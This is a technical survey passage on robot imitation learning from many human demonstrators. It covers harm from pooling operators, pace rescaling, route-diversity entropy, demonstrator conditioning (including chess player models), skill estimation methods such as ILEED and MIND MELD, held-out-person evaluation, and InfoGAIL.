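It is unclear whether diffusion policies avoid the harm from mixing demonstrations. In a smaller experiment with eight training runs and two dataset sizes, their excess at 25 seconds was about 11%, but the interval was −9% to 35%. The recurrent policies' interval also included zero, so the experiment was too small to detect an effect of this size in either kind of policy. It did confirm the role of pace, since diffusion policies trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded in 75% of attempts for Better and 62% for Worse within 25 seconds, but in 76% and 75% within 100 seconds.

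All of these results come from four operators and two simulated tasks, and the policies received exact object positions instead of camera images. The intervals measure only how results vary between training runs, not how much they would change with four other operators.

### Differences in pace

Differences in speed could partly explain why mixing operators' demonstrations hurts performance. Many policies output action blocks of a fixed length, and two operators who follow the same path at different speeds cover different distances in one block. The training data then pair the same image with two different blocks. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, describe this as variation in action rate. They want to remove it while keeping differences in route, which they regard as meaningful strategies.

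Simple fixes for differences in operators' speed remove too much variation or too little. Making every movement equally fast would also remove the slowing that a task requires, such as when a robot aligns a plug with a socket. Stretching or compressing whole demonstrations to the same duration leaves differences in pace within them, and it ignores that some starting positions require longer movements.

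Shi and colleagues instead train a separate network to predict, from the camera images, how much the robot's hand usually moves during one block. They measure movement by scaling each dimension of the hand's displacement to a common range and adding up the absolute values. For each training example, they take enough recorded actions to cover the predicted amount and resample them to the standard block length. To limit the effect of prediction errors, they keep the number of recorded actions between half and one and a half times the standard length.

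Suppose one operator moves the hand 8 centimetres in a block of 24 actions and another moves it 12. If the network predicts 10 centimetres, the method takes 30 actions from the slower operator and 20 from the faster one, then resamples both to 24. Both examples then cover 10 centimetres along their original paths. Averaging the operators' speeds does little harm because an intermediate speed usually works. The method also preserves any slowness that all operators share in a given situation, whether the task needs it or it is only a convention.

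Shi and colleagues tested the method on GO-1, a large robot policy, using AgiBot World, a collection of more than a million demonstrations on one type of robot. They pretrained the policy on a tenth of the collection, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of the test tasks. A real robot poured water, folded shorts, made a sandwich and wiped a table, and people scored it from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Using rescaled demonstrations in both training stages raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, about the same gain as from 2.5 times as much pretraining data. With the full collection, rescaling raised the average from 0.58 to 0.64.

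The gains were largest when fine-tuning data was scarce. With 15 demonstrations per task, rescaling them raised the score from 0.35 to 0.52 for the sandwich and from 0.38 to 0.53 for the table. With the most data, the scores rose from 0.70 to 0.79 and from 0.83 to 0.93. However, an appendix table gives only 0.72 and 0.85 for what appears to be the same setting, so it is uncertain how much rescaling helps when applied only at the fine-tuning stage.

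None of these experiments varied the number of operators. Shi and colleagues compared the same recordings before and after rescaling, which shows that uneven action rates make learning harder. But one person's speed also varies between attempts, and rescaling removes that variation too. So the results do not show how much of the difficulty comes from differences between people, or whether the same number of demonstrations from fewer operators would work better.

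The robomimic experiments compared policies trained on one operator's demonstrations with policies trained on two operators', and they give mixed evidence on whether differences in pace cause the loss from pooling. Guo and colleagues report that policies trained on the two Better operators separately took a median of 7.6 and 11.2 seconds to succeed. For the two Worse operators, the medians were 18.5 and 18.8 seconds, and pooling them seemed to do less harm, as expected if differences in pace cause the loss. Yet pairs of one Better and one Worse operator, whose paces differed by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5, showed no clear loss beyond that of the two Better operators. Nobody has tested the explanation directly by rescaling the robomimic demonstrations to a common pace and measuring the loss from pooling again.

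Rescaling does not suit dynamic tasks such as table tennis, where the speed of a movement determines its effect. It also requires a robot controller precise enough to follow movements at speeds that nobody recorded.

### Measuring consistency before training

Ideally, a team would detect harmful differences before training a policy. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) proposes a measure called action variance, which is how widely actions spread within groups of nearby recorded states. A companion measure, state similarity, is the average group size as a share of the dataset. Someone has to choose how close states must be to share a group. If the distance is too small, every state forms its own group and the variance is zero. If it is too large, the groups combine situations that need different actions.

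Action variance can also be the same for different kinds of disagreement. In the steering example, half the people steer at −30 degrees and half at +30, which gives a variance of 900. The variance is also 900 when people in open space choose angles spread smoothly around straight ahead with a standard deviation of 30 degrees, but in that case the average action is safe.

An operator's actions can look inconsistent when the policy cannot observe what the operator saw. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) points out that operators rely on what their display shows, so their actions may depend on cues missing from the policy's input. Suppose an operator always grips green fruit firmly and red fruit gently. If the policy receives only the positions of the fruit, its training data will contain two grip strengths for the same state, even though the operator was consistent.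 Adding colour to the policy's input would resolve the conflict without discarding any data.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, measure only the variety of routes. They begin by keeping the parts of a demonstration in which the hand moves freely, leaving out contact with objects. They then process each path as follows:

1. Place 50 points at equal distances along the path, which removes all information about speed.
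2. Shift the path so that it ends at the origin, and rotate it to match the orientation of the target.
3. Divide all coordinates by the distance between the path's start and end, so that a short reach and a long reach of the same shape become identical.

Each path is now a list of 150 numbers. A standard decomposition finds independent directions in which these lists vary, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. If pⱼ is the share of the total variance in direction j, the geometric entropy is

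H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ + ln(Σ λⱼ).

The first term grows with the number of ways the paths differ, and the second with the size of the differences. If the total variance is 2 and the paths differ only in how high they arc, H is 0 + ln 2, or about 0.7. If the same variance is spread equally over four independent directions, H is ln 4 + ln 2, or about 2.1. Because H depends only on variances, it is the same for two separate routes as for a continuous range of routes with the same variances.

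Luo and colleagues controlled how much the routes varied by generating simulated demonstrations with a motion planner. The arm had to pass through a point on a circle above its target before descending. A wider circle gave more varied approaches, with entropy rising from 2.90 to 3.67. When the arm always passed through the same point on the widest circle, entropy was only 3.00. They trained diffusion policies on 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of two tasks, stacking cubes and inserting a peg into a hole.

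Success often rose with entropy at first and then fell. Luo and colleagues attribute the rise to better coverage, since a policy trained on only one narrow path cannot recover when something pushes it off. They attribute the fall to conflicting routes, especially near contact, where a blend of two approaches may miss the object. With more demonstrations, success peaked at a lower entropy.

They also fine-tuned π0.5, a large robot model pretrained by Physical Intelligence, on the cube task. Its success fell almost steadily as entropy rose. Luo and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to handle varied situations in pretraining, so higher entropy added only conflict. The comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because π0.5 also has a different architecture from the diffusion policy.

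Three people recorded 100 demonstrations on a real robot arm at each of five levels of diversity. As diversity increased, success at stacking cubes again rose and then fell, peaking at an entropy of about 3.3, while success at putting a toy in a basket and opening a drawer only declined. These people varied their routes deliberately, so the results do not show whether natural differences between operators provide the same coverage.

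### Guiding new demonstrators

An earlier approach tried to prevent conflicts during recording. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, start with a base policy trained on one skilled operator and compare each new person's actions with it. They train five networks on the base data and treat a state as familiar if the networks' predictions for it differ by less than a threshold. In a familiar state s, the compatibility of a new action a is

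M = 1 − min((π(s) − a)²/λ, 1),

where π(s) is the base policy's action and λ is a tolerance. In an unfamiliar state, M is 1 whatever the action. With the tolerance of 0.4 that they used on Square, a squared difference of 0.1 in a familiar state gives a compatibility of 0.75, and any squared difference of 0.4 or more gives zero. New people may therefore add behaviour where the base policy is uncertain, but must agree with it elsewhere.

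In their tests on existing recordings, the effect of adding demonstrations depended on the operator. A base policy trained on 50 Square demonstrations succeeded in 38.7% of attempts. Adding 50 demonstrations from one of robomimic's Better operators raised this to 54.3%, while adding 50 from one of the Okay operators lowered it to 27.3%. Removing incompatible actions from the Okay operator's data brought success back to 37.3%. Filtering did not always help. On a task of placing a hammer in a drawer, adding five demonstrations from one operator to 25 base demonstrations reduced success from 24.7% to 4.0%, and it remained at 4.0% after filtering.

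Gandhi and colleagues then built an interface to guide people as they record demonstrations. It first shows five examples of the base behaviour. During recording, an indicator turns green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If more than 5% of the actions have zero compatibility, the interface rejects the demonstration and plays its three worst passages next to a similar base demonstration.

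User studies compared policies retrained on guided and unguided demonstrations:

| Task | Participants | Base policy | Unguided data added | Guided data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut on a peg (simulated) | 16, in two groups | 13.3% | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Hammer in a drawer (simulated) | 4, both conditions | 24.7% | 20.8% | 31.8% |
| Fried egg from pan to plate (real robot) | 4, both conditions | 60.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |

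In the egg task, the base operator tilted the pan forward. Some unguided participants tilted it sideways, and a policy trained on both methods moved sideways and forward at once before failing. The gains from guidance in the egg and hammer tasks are large, but all four participants recorded without guidance first, so practice may account for part of the gains. The round nut study avoided this problem by assigning people to groups at random, and its gain was much smaller. Filtering the unguided demonstrations afterwards barely helped in the two simulated tasks, where the success rates were 9.7% and 22.0%.

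Guidance makes the base operator's way of doing the task the standard for everyone. In Gandhi and colleagues' example of pouring cereal and milk, if the first person pours the cereal first, the interface will push everyone else to do so too. Once everyone follows that order, comparing the recordings can no longer reveal that it began as one person's habit.

### When more people help

The results of these studies seem to conflict on whether adding less skilled operators helps. The kind of policy is a more likely explanation than the amount of data, since Guo and colleagues found a benefit from adding as few as 12 Worse demonstrations to 12 Better ones, while Gandhi and colleagues found harm from adding 50 Okay demonstrations to 50 from a skilled operator. The policies that benefited had both memory, which addresses switching between people, and a mixture output, which addresses averaging them.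 Gandhi and colleagues tried each separately. Adding the same Okay operator's data lowered success from 23.3% to 10.0% for a policy with a mixture output but no memory, and from 30.7% to 10.7% for a recurrent policy with a single output.

This explanation is tentative because the studies also differed in other training details. Even the most compatible operator's demonstrations barely improved Gandhi and colleagues' recurrent policy, so that policy may have been poor at learning this task.

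Differences in pace between operators make their demonstrations conflict and, except in dynamic tasks, bring little benefit because they add no new positions or routes. More data reduces the harm but does not remove it. Shi and colleagues found that rescaling helped at every dataset size they tested, and that pretraining on the full collection did not eliminate the benefit.

Differences in skill have more mixed effects, because a less skilled operator's mistakes also show how to recover. On Square, 38 of the 100 Worse demonstrations included a second grasp or a lost grasp before succeeding, compared with 9 of the 100 Better ones. Among policies trained on 100 Worse demonstrations, about half of the successes that came after 25 seconds also included a second or lost grasp. A policy trained only on smooth demonstrations has fewer examples of what to do after dropping the nut. Testing whether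 these recoveries make the Worse demonstrations useful would require removing them and retraining, which Guo and colleagues did not do.

Variety in routes has the clearest benefit, but Luo and colleagues found that less of it is useful as the learner improves. There may be a similar pattern for skill in the robomimic data. When Guo and colleagues let the slopes of their fitted lines differ, the relative disadvantage of using Worse demonstrations on Square grew by 31% between sets of 12 and 100, with an interval from 5% to 68%. Early in a collection, the policy can learn something new from almost any successful demonstration. Later, most situations already have examples, and another person's different way of handling them mainly adds conflicting ones.

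The results with π0.5 suggest that a pretrained model does better when fine-tuned on demonstrations that follow one route, if the task needs only one. None of these studies varied the number of operators who supplied the fine-tuning data, so the effect of pretraining on the performance lost by pooling operators' demonstrations is still unmeasured.

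## Telling the model who is demonstrating

If a dataset records who made each demonstration, a team can avoid some of the problems of pooling without discarding anyone's data. Demonstrator conditioning gives the policy the person's identity, or a vector representing it, as an extra input. The policy can then learn a different action for each person in the same state, while using everyone's demonstrations to learn what people do the same way.

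### One network for everyone

The demonstrator's identity can be a token, such as an operator number that an engineer adds to the robot's written instructions. It can also be a learned vector, a list of numbers for each person that training adjusts along with the network. The difference is small in practice because a network turns any token into a vector before using it.

Write θ for the network's weights, which everyone shares, and zᵢ for demonstrator i's vector. Training minimises

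L = −Σᵢ Σ log π_θ(a | s, zᵢ),

where the inner sum runs over demonstrator i's recorded states and actions. Every recording changes the shared weights, but each person's vector changes only in response to that person's recordings.

In the cup example, knowing who is demonstrating lets a policy with a single output steer at −10 for the six people who go left and +10 for the four who go right, instead of at their average. Identity also prevents switching midway, because it stays the same throughout an attempt. If each of the three button-pressers always follows one plan, identity alone determines whether to perform 110, 101 or 011. Identity doesn't help with someone who alternates between routes, because that person's average still leads into the obstacle.

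Engineers often remove the identity at random during training, replacing it with a blank in a share q of the examples. The training penalty becomes

(1 − q) × (penalty with identity) + q × (penalty with blank).

When the input is blank, the network has to predict actions without knowing who took them, so it learns the pooled policy. The same network also learns each person's behaviour, and the user chooses between the two by entering a name or leaving it out. A high q leaves fewer examples for learning individual styles. Allshire and colleagues supplied the operator's number with probability 0.2 during pretraining, so the input was blank most of the time.

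### Borrowing from other people

Conditioning on who is demonstrating helps with people who gave few demonstrations, because the network only has to learn from those demonstrations how each person differs from others, not the whole task.

A simple calculation shows the benefit. Suppose people's habitual placements of a cup differ from the group's average with a standard deviation of 4 millimetres, and one person's attempts scatter around that person's habit with a standard deviation of 8. After n attempts, the best estimate of the habit gives the person's own average the weight

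w = 4² / (4² + 8²/n)

and gives the group's average the rest. With four attempts, w is 0.5. The typical error is then 2.8 millimetres, compared with 4 for either average alone. The weight is 0.2 after one attempt and 0.8 after sixteen. A neural network does not compute this formula, but starting a person's vector near other people's and adjusting it on a few recordings has a similar effect.

For a newcomer with no demonstrations, the safest input is the blank, if training included it. The average of everyone's vectors is riskier. Suppose the vector is a single number, −1 for people who pass an obstacle on the left and +1 for people who pass it on the right, and the policy's steering angle is ten times that number. Averaging one person of each kind gives 0, so the policy steers straight into the obstacle. A pooled policy with several modes would take one of the two routes.

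If the newcomer has given a few demonstrations, an engineer can freeze the shared weights and fit only a new vector. If the robot doesn't need to imitate the newcomer, it can use the identity of a proficient demonstrator instead.

### Evidence from individual chess players

Conditioning on identity is useful only if personal style is stable enough to learn. Chess is a good test of this because some online players have tens of thousands of recorded games.

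McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, began with Maia, a family of networks that predict the moves of typical players at a given rating. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each of 400 Lichess players and compared it with the Maia network for the nearest rating. The table gives the share of moves that each predicted correctly, leaving out the opening moves:

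| Games by the player | Nearest Maia | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, the personal model did worse than the pooled one, probably because it overfitted. With 5,000 or more, it did better, and the gains held in games from a later month that the training data did not include.

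The models can also identify players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues took one player's moves from 100 games and checked which of the 400 personal models predicted them best. It was the right player's model 98% of the time. Part of this accuracy comes from favourite openings. When they used only moves after the thirtieth, counting both players' moves, accuracy fell to 55%, still far above the 0.25% expected by chance. Skill explains little of it, since a simple classifier given only how much each move worsened the player's position was right at most 1.4% of the time. Errors also have a personal pattern, as serious mistakes alone were enough to identify players 99% of the time.

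Few people have played 5,000 games, which takes about 1,000 hours. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced the requirement to 20 games by sharing weights across players. They started from Maia-2, a single network with one vector for each of 11 rating groups, and proceeded in two steps:

1. Choose players with long histories, give each a vector, and train these vectors and the shared weights together.
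2. For a newcomer, start from the vector of the newcomer's rating group or of the most similar known player, then fit only that vector to the newcomer's games.

With 20 games, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%, while fine-tuning Maia-2 directly on 20 games barely improved it. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the first step, which makes the shared weights more responsive to differences between individuals.

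Results for 16 chess champions fit this explanation. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, also gave each player a vector but kept Maia-2's weights frozen throughout. Average accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%, although the players did have distinct styles to learn. On a measure of how much the distributions of board changes produced by players' moves differed, where 0 means identical, two sets of games by the same champion scored at most 0.069, and games by different champions scored at least 0.101. Part of that gap may reflect when each champion played, since opening theory changes over time. Champions may also be harder to predict than ordinary players, so the contrast with Tang and colleagues does not isolate the effect of the first step.

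A style could also depend on the opponent. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) tested this with eight elite players, learning a vector for each only from games against players outside the group. Hanna then had the models play one another and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the eight, none of which the models had seen. With one method, he tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight learned styles to the eight names, and the correct assignment best matched the openings in the real games. That method barely improved the match to the real proportions of wins, draws and losses. The other method improved that match more but improved the match to the openings less, so a vector can capture one aspect of a person's play and miss another.

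### An operator's number in the instructions

Allshire and colleagues tested demonstrator conditioning on a real robot folding T-shirts. They had about 269 hours of demonstrations and kept the later half of each operator's, when the operator had more practice. They used a diffusion policy that they had pretrained on 7,000 hours of other robot data.

They compared three fine-tuned models. The baseline was trained on demonstrations from all operators, without operator numbers. The second was trained only on demonstrations from the operator with the most recordings, who was proficient and supplied 1,183 demonstrations averaging 59 seconds. The third was trained on demonstrations from all operators, with the operator's number included in the instructions for a random subset of examples. They ran this third model with the proficient operator's number, with no number, and with the number of a slower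 operator, whose 226 demonstrations averaged 205 seconds and produced less tidy folds.

Each of the five conditions had ten trials, with two shirts the robot had not seen, each crumpled in five ways. Each trial could earn up to five points for stages of the task, and trials that ran out of time count as 390 seconds.

| Training data | Operator number in use | Mean score | Completed | Mean time | Folds of high / medium / low quality |
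|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All operators, no numbers | None | 3.8 | 4 of 10 | 302 s | 2 / 2 / 0 |
| Proficient operator only | None | 3.3 | 2 of 10 | 369 s | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| All operators, with numbers | Proficient operator | 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 237 s | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| All operators, with numbers | None | 4.4 | 6 of 10 | 247 s | 1 / 4 / 1 |
| All operators, with numbers | Slower operator | 4.0 | 5 of 10 | 277 s | 1 / 1 / 3 |

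The success rates fall in the order that conditioning should produce, but ten trials per condition are too few to establish most of the differences. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this extreme if two conditions had the same true success rate. That probability is 0.17 for 8 completions against the baseline's 4, and 0.35 for 8 against 5, the comparison between the two operators' numbers. Reliably detecting a real difference between 80% and 50% would take about 40 trials per condition.

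Allshire and colleagues conclude that training with operator numbers helps even when nobody enters one. Their evidence is 6 completions compared with 4, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about two times in three.

The largest gap is between the model conditioned on the proficient operator and the model trained on that operator alone, at 8 against 2. Chance alone would produce a gap this large with probability 0.02, which is only moderate evidence because five conditions allow ten comparisons. The single-operator model was also trained for 30,000 steps, rather than the 100,000 used for the others, because it overfitted when trained longer. More training would therefore probably not have fixed its poor result, but the comparison can't show how much of that result comes from having less data.

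The policy takes a few of its most recent actions as input to keep its movements smooth, and how many it takes had as large an effect as the operator's number. With the proficient operator's number, using four recent actions instead of one reduced completions from 8 to 5.

Fold quality is the clearest sign that style transferred. The robot produced a fold of high or medium quality in 7 of 10 trials when given the proficient operator's number and in 2 of 10 when given the slower operator's. If the choice of number had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur with a probability of 0.07. With the proficient operator's number, the robot also often went back to flatten a partly folded shirt, which Allshire and colleagues attribute to that operator's stricter standards.

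Pace did not transfer in the same way. Assuming every uncompleted trial ran to the time limit, completed trials averaged 199 seconds with the proficient operator's number and 164 seconds with the slower operator's. The overall average was longer with the slower operator's number only because more of those trials ran out of time.

### Estimating each person's skill

Identity can also help a learner to decide whose actions to trust. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduced a method called ILEED, which assumes that everyone follows the same optimal policy π* with varying reliability. When there are K possible actions, demonstrator i takes action a with probability

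πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / K,

where ρᵢ(s) is the person's skill in state s. A person with skill 1 follows the optimal policy, and a person with skill 0 acts at random. To let skill vary by situation, ILEED learns a vector of the abilities that each state requires and a vector of each person's abilities. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy and the skills together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. The robot then follows π* alone.

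Suppose the optimal policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Someone with skill 1/7 takes them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Pooling equal numbers of demonstrations from this person and a fully skilled one gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If ILEED estimates the skills correctly, it recovers 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

On robomimic's Square task, Beliaev and colleagues compared ILEED with the recurrent policy of Mandlekar and colleagues:

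| Operators in the training data | Recurrent policy | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Okay | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Better | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Worse and Better | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% |

ILEED's advantage is largest within a single skill group and disappears with all six operators. If the advantage came from telling skilled operators from unskilled ones, it should be largest when the data contain both. The larger datasets leave less room for improvement, which may explain part of the pattern, but these results are weak evidence that the advantage comes from estimating skill.

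These policies also used one skill level per person. Beliaev and colleagues found that letting skill vary by situation made a difference only in their last experiment, which used three simulated demonstrators. Each was expert at one of three small navigation tasks and acted almost randomly in the other two. ILEED's average reward was 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.10 for behaviour cloning. With one skill level per person, its reward fell to 0.19.

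ILEED shares a weakness with the model in *Imitating the Imperfect*: it can mistake an unusual style for poor skill. It attributes every departure from π* to random error. Suppose six people always pass the obstacle on the left, four always pass on the right, and the possible actions are left, right and straight ahead. All ten succeed every time. ILEED can explain the recordings in two ways:

- Everyone is fully skilled, and the optimal policy goes left 60% of the time and right 40%. The average log-probability of the recorded actions is 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or −0.67.
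- The optimal policy always goes left, and the four who go right act at random. The average is 0.6 ln 1 + 0.4 ln(1/3), or −0.44.

The second explanation fits better, so ILEED estimates that four skilled people have almost no skill, even though they never steered into the obstacle and people acting at random would have done so a third of the time. For continuous actions, ILEED represents low skill by widening the bell curves of a mixture. It can then keep both routes if they are far enough apart compared with the ordinary scatter around each.

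### Learning how each person's corrections go wrong

In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues take the standard of good behaviour from calibration tasks with known answers instead of inferring it from the demonstrators. Their method applies to corrections, in which a person watches a robot act and indicates what it should have done. In their study, participants turned a steering wheel to show how a simulated self-driving car should have steered.

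Everyone began with the same recorded drives. For each moment, a path planner and a controller calculated the ideal wheel position oₜ. If a participant's correction was aₜ, its error was

dₜ = oₜ − aₜ.

A network learns to predict this error from the corrections shortly before and after that moment, together with a vector for the participant. Training also rewards the network when the vector can be recovered from the corrections and their predicted errors, which keeps the vector informative about the person. On a new task, the system adds the predicted error to each correction before training the car on it. If someone habitually turns the wheel 20 degrees too far, this subtracts about 20 degrees.

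Schrum and colleagues trained the network on 76 participants. They then froze it and, for each of 42 newcomers, started the vector at the average of the original participants' vectors and fitted it to the newcomer's calibration drives. The method improved the corrections by 55% for the original participants and by 37.6% for the newcomers. The learned vectors also correlated with participants' habits of turning the wheel too far or not far enough (r = −0.47) and of reacting too early or too late (r = 0.49).

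The newcomers then taught the car to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Cars that learned from the adjusted corrections reached the goal 2.1 times as often as cars that learned from unadjusted ones. The benefit was larger for people who reacted late. The study didn't test applying the same adjustment to everyone, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from personalisation.

MIND MELD treats any consistent difference from the planner's answer as an error. Suppose the planner steers at +30 degrees to pass an obstacle on the right, while a participant steers at −30 because they prefer the equally safe left. The method records an error of 60 degrees. If it learns to add the full 60, it replaces the participant's route with the planner's. If it adds only 30, the car drives straight into the obstacle. In such cases MIND MELD favours the style of whoever designed the planner, whereas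 ILEED favours the majority's style.

### Quality labels

Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discern*, argue that nobody can reliably estimate skill from demonstrations without some outside information about quality. Equally good people may behave very differently, so neither the spread of their actions nor their similarity to an expert is a sufficient measure. Their method learns from a small set of demonstrations with labels such as good, okay and bad, and then selects good ones from a larger unlabelled set:

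1. Cut each demonstration into short segments and record how far through the demonstration each one occurs, since the same movement can be sensible early on and a sign of trouble later.
2. Train a network to turn segments into vectors, placing segments of the same quality closer together than segments of different quality.
3. Train another network to score the vectors, so that segments from better demonstrations score higher.
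4. Select the new demonstrations with the largest share of segments that score as good.

Labels keep the scoring network from penalizing an unusual style only if the labelled set includes that style. If the demonstrations labelled good include both routes around the obstacle, the network has to rate both highly. But it can still learn that going right is bad if every labelled example of the right-hand route is clumsy.

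Kuhar and colleagues tested the method on Square, where half of the 300 demonstrations had labels. When all six operators appeared in both halves, 43 of the 50 demonstrations the method selected were good. Policies trained on these 50 and the 50 best labelled demonstrations succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with 54% for ILEED and 44% for a random selection.

Robomimic labels quality by operator, so a method could do well in that test by recognising the two Better operators. In a harder test, the labelled half came from three operators, one from each group, and the method had to select demonstrations by the other three. It chose 39 good ones out of 50. A simpler method that learned from the same labels but skipped the second step and the timing information chose 27. Much of what the method learned therefore carries over to other people, but it may have learned mostly to judge pace, since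 Worse operators take about twice as long. The test does not show whether the method would recognise a skilled operator with an unfamiliar technique.

### Testing on people the model has never seen

Kuhar and colleagues' harder test is a held-out-person test, which keeps all data from some people out of training. The usual random split by recording puts the same people in both the training and test data, so a model can score well by learning their habits.

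In an early example from language research, *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied datasets in which a few paid annotators had written most of the questions or sentences. Models did better when given the annotator's identity as an input, and they could recognise the most productive annotators from their writing. They often did worse on examples by annotators who had written none of the training data. Geva and colleagues recommended that different people write the training and test examples.

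Which split is appropriate depends on how people will use the model:

| Data kept out of training | Question that the test answers |
|---|---|
| Some recordings by every person | How well does the model predict people it already knows? |
| Everything by some people | How well does it work for a newcomer without any data? |
| All but a few recordings by some people | How well does it adapt to a newcomer? |

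McIlroy-Young and colleagues answer the first question with their chess results, and Tang and colleagues answer the third with their results for newcomers with 20 games. MIND MELD improved corrections by 55% for familiar people but by 37.6% for others, which shows how much a test on familiar people can overstate the benefit for others.

In these tests, the number of people matters more than the number of recordings. Schrum and colleagues had 42 newcomers, but a robomimic test that holds out three operators has a sample size of three, however many demonstrations each one made. Rotating which operators are held out uses the data better, but all the results still come from the same six people.

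A robot policy can predict a newcomer's actions poorly and still do the task. For example, a policy that always passes the obstacle on the left will mispredict a newcomer who goes right, but it will still put the cup on the shelf. A team that only wants the task done should therefore also measure how often the robot succeeds. If the newcomers share the original group's conventions, the model can pass the test even if it has learned those conventions as part of the task.

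## Inferring styles without labels

Many datasets do not record who made each demonstration. A learner can then infer a latent code, an unlabelled variable meant to represent style. After training, a user can pick a value of the code to set the policy's style, just as they would with an operator's number. During training, however, no label links a value to a recording, so the training objective has to make the values correspond to styles.

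### Adding a code to adversarial imitation

The best-known method of this kind is InfoGAIL, by Li and colleagues. It extends adversarial imitation. The discriminator's output D(s, a) is its estimate of the probability that the policy π, rather than a demonstrator, produced a state-action pair. The objective is

min over π, max over D: E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_demo[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π),

where E_π is an average over the policy's pairs and E_demo an average over the demonstrators'. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase this sum and the policy to decrease it. H(π) measures how random the policy's actions are, and its weight λ controls how strongly training favours randomness. Once both sets of pairs have the same distribution, the best discriminator can only output 1/2.

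InfoGAIL assumes that the demonstrations come from a mixture of policies. At the start of each practice run, it draws a code c from a fixed distribution p(c), and the policy π(a | s, c) keeps that code until the run ends. With two equally likely codes, the policy could pass an obstacle on the left when c = 1 and on the right when c = 2. It could also ignore c and pick a side at random. Both policies produce the same state-action pairs in the same proportions. Since the discriminator never receives c, it cannot score the policy that uses the code higher.

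Li and colleagues therefore add a recogniser Q, a network that predicts the code from the policy's behaviour. They want a high mutual information I(c; τ) between the code and the trajectory τ, which is the amount by which seeing the trajectory reduces uncertainty about the code. Calculating it exactly requires the true probability of each code given a trajectory, so they use a lower bound:

L_I = E[log Q(c | τ)] + H(c) ≤ I(c; τ).

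H(c) is the uncertainty about the code before anyone sees the trajectory. The two sides are equal when Q gives the true probabilities, and any error in Q lowers the left side. For two equally likely codes, H(c) is ln 2, or 0.69. If the code doesn't affect the policy's actions, the best recogniser always gives each code a probability of 1/2, so E[log Q] is −0.69 and L_I is zero. If the recogniser always gives the correct code a probability of 0.9, L_I is 0.69 + ln 0.9, or 0.59.

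The full objective subtracts λ₁L_I, so the policy now gains from using the code. Processing whole trajectories of camera images would cost too much, so Li and colleagues replace Q(c | τ) with Q(c | s, a), which sees one pair at a time. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Draw a code for each practice run and keep it fixed throughout the run.
2. Sample equal numbers of pairs from the practice runs and the demonstrations.
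3. Adjust D to distinguish the two sets of pairs.
4. Adjust Q to predict each run's code from its pairs.
5. Adjust the policy by reinforcement learning, so that D mistakes its pairs for the demonstrators' and Q predicts its codes correctly.

The recogniser trains only on the policy's own runs. The demonstrations affect what the codes mean indirectly, through the discriminator, which pushes the policy towards behaviour that people showed. After training, the recogniser can also assign codes to the demonstrations. The numbering is arbitrary, so code 1 may mean left in one training run and right in another.

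### Circles, turns and overtaking

Li and colleagues first tested InfoGAIL on a point moving across a plane at constant speed, using demonstrations that followed three different circular paths. They gave behaviour cloning, plain adversarial imitation (GAIL) and InfoGAIL the same network with a three-valued code, but only InfoGAIL had the information term. Behaviour cloning drifted away from the circles. GAIL produced circles, but its codes did not separate the three paths. InfoGAIL produced a different path for each code.

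They then trained policies on camera images from a driving simulator. In one dataset the driver turned from the inside or the outside lane, and in the other the driver overtook a car on the left or the right. Each dataset had 80 demonstrations of 100 frames, and the code had two equally likely values. By the end of training, the two codes produced clearly different manoeuvres, with a few exceptions. The recogniser also separated almost all steps of the turning demonstrations. For overtaking, Li and colleagues compared it with other ways of assigning each recorded step to a side:

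| Method | Trained with labels | Steps assigned to the right side |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 50% |
| k-means clustering | No | 55.4% |
| Principal component analysis | No | 61.7% |
| InfoGAIL | No | 81.9% |
| Support vector machine | Yes | 85.8% |
| Convolutional network | Yes | 90.8% |

InfoGAIL came within four percentage points of the accuracy of a support vector machine, a supervised classifier. Besides its objective, InfoGAIL had the advantage over k-means of being able to train in the simulator. Even the best supervised classifier misclassified 9% of the steps, perhaps because some steps come before any sign of the driver's choice.

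On the overtaking task, plain GAIL passed the other car on the right and then swerved sharply to the left. Li and colleagues attribute this error to the discriminator, which receives only one state-action pair at a time. The policy could therefore match pairs from left-hand overtaking without overtaking on the left. A code that stays fixed for the whole run reduces this problem by pushing the policy towards two separate paths.

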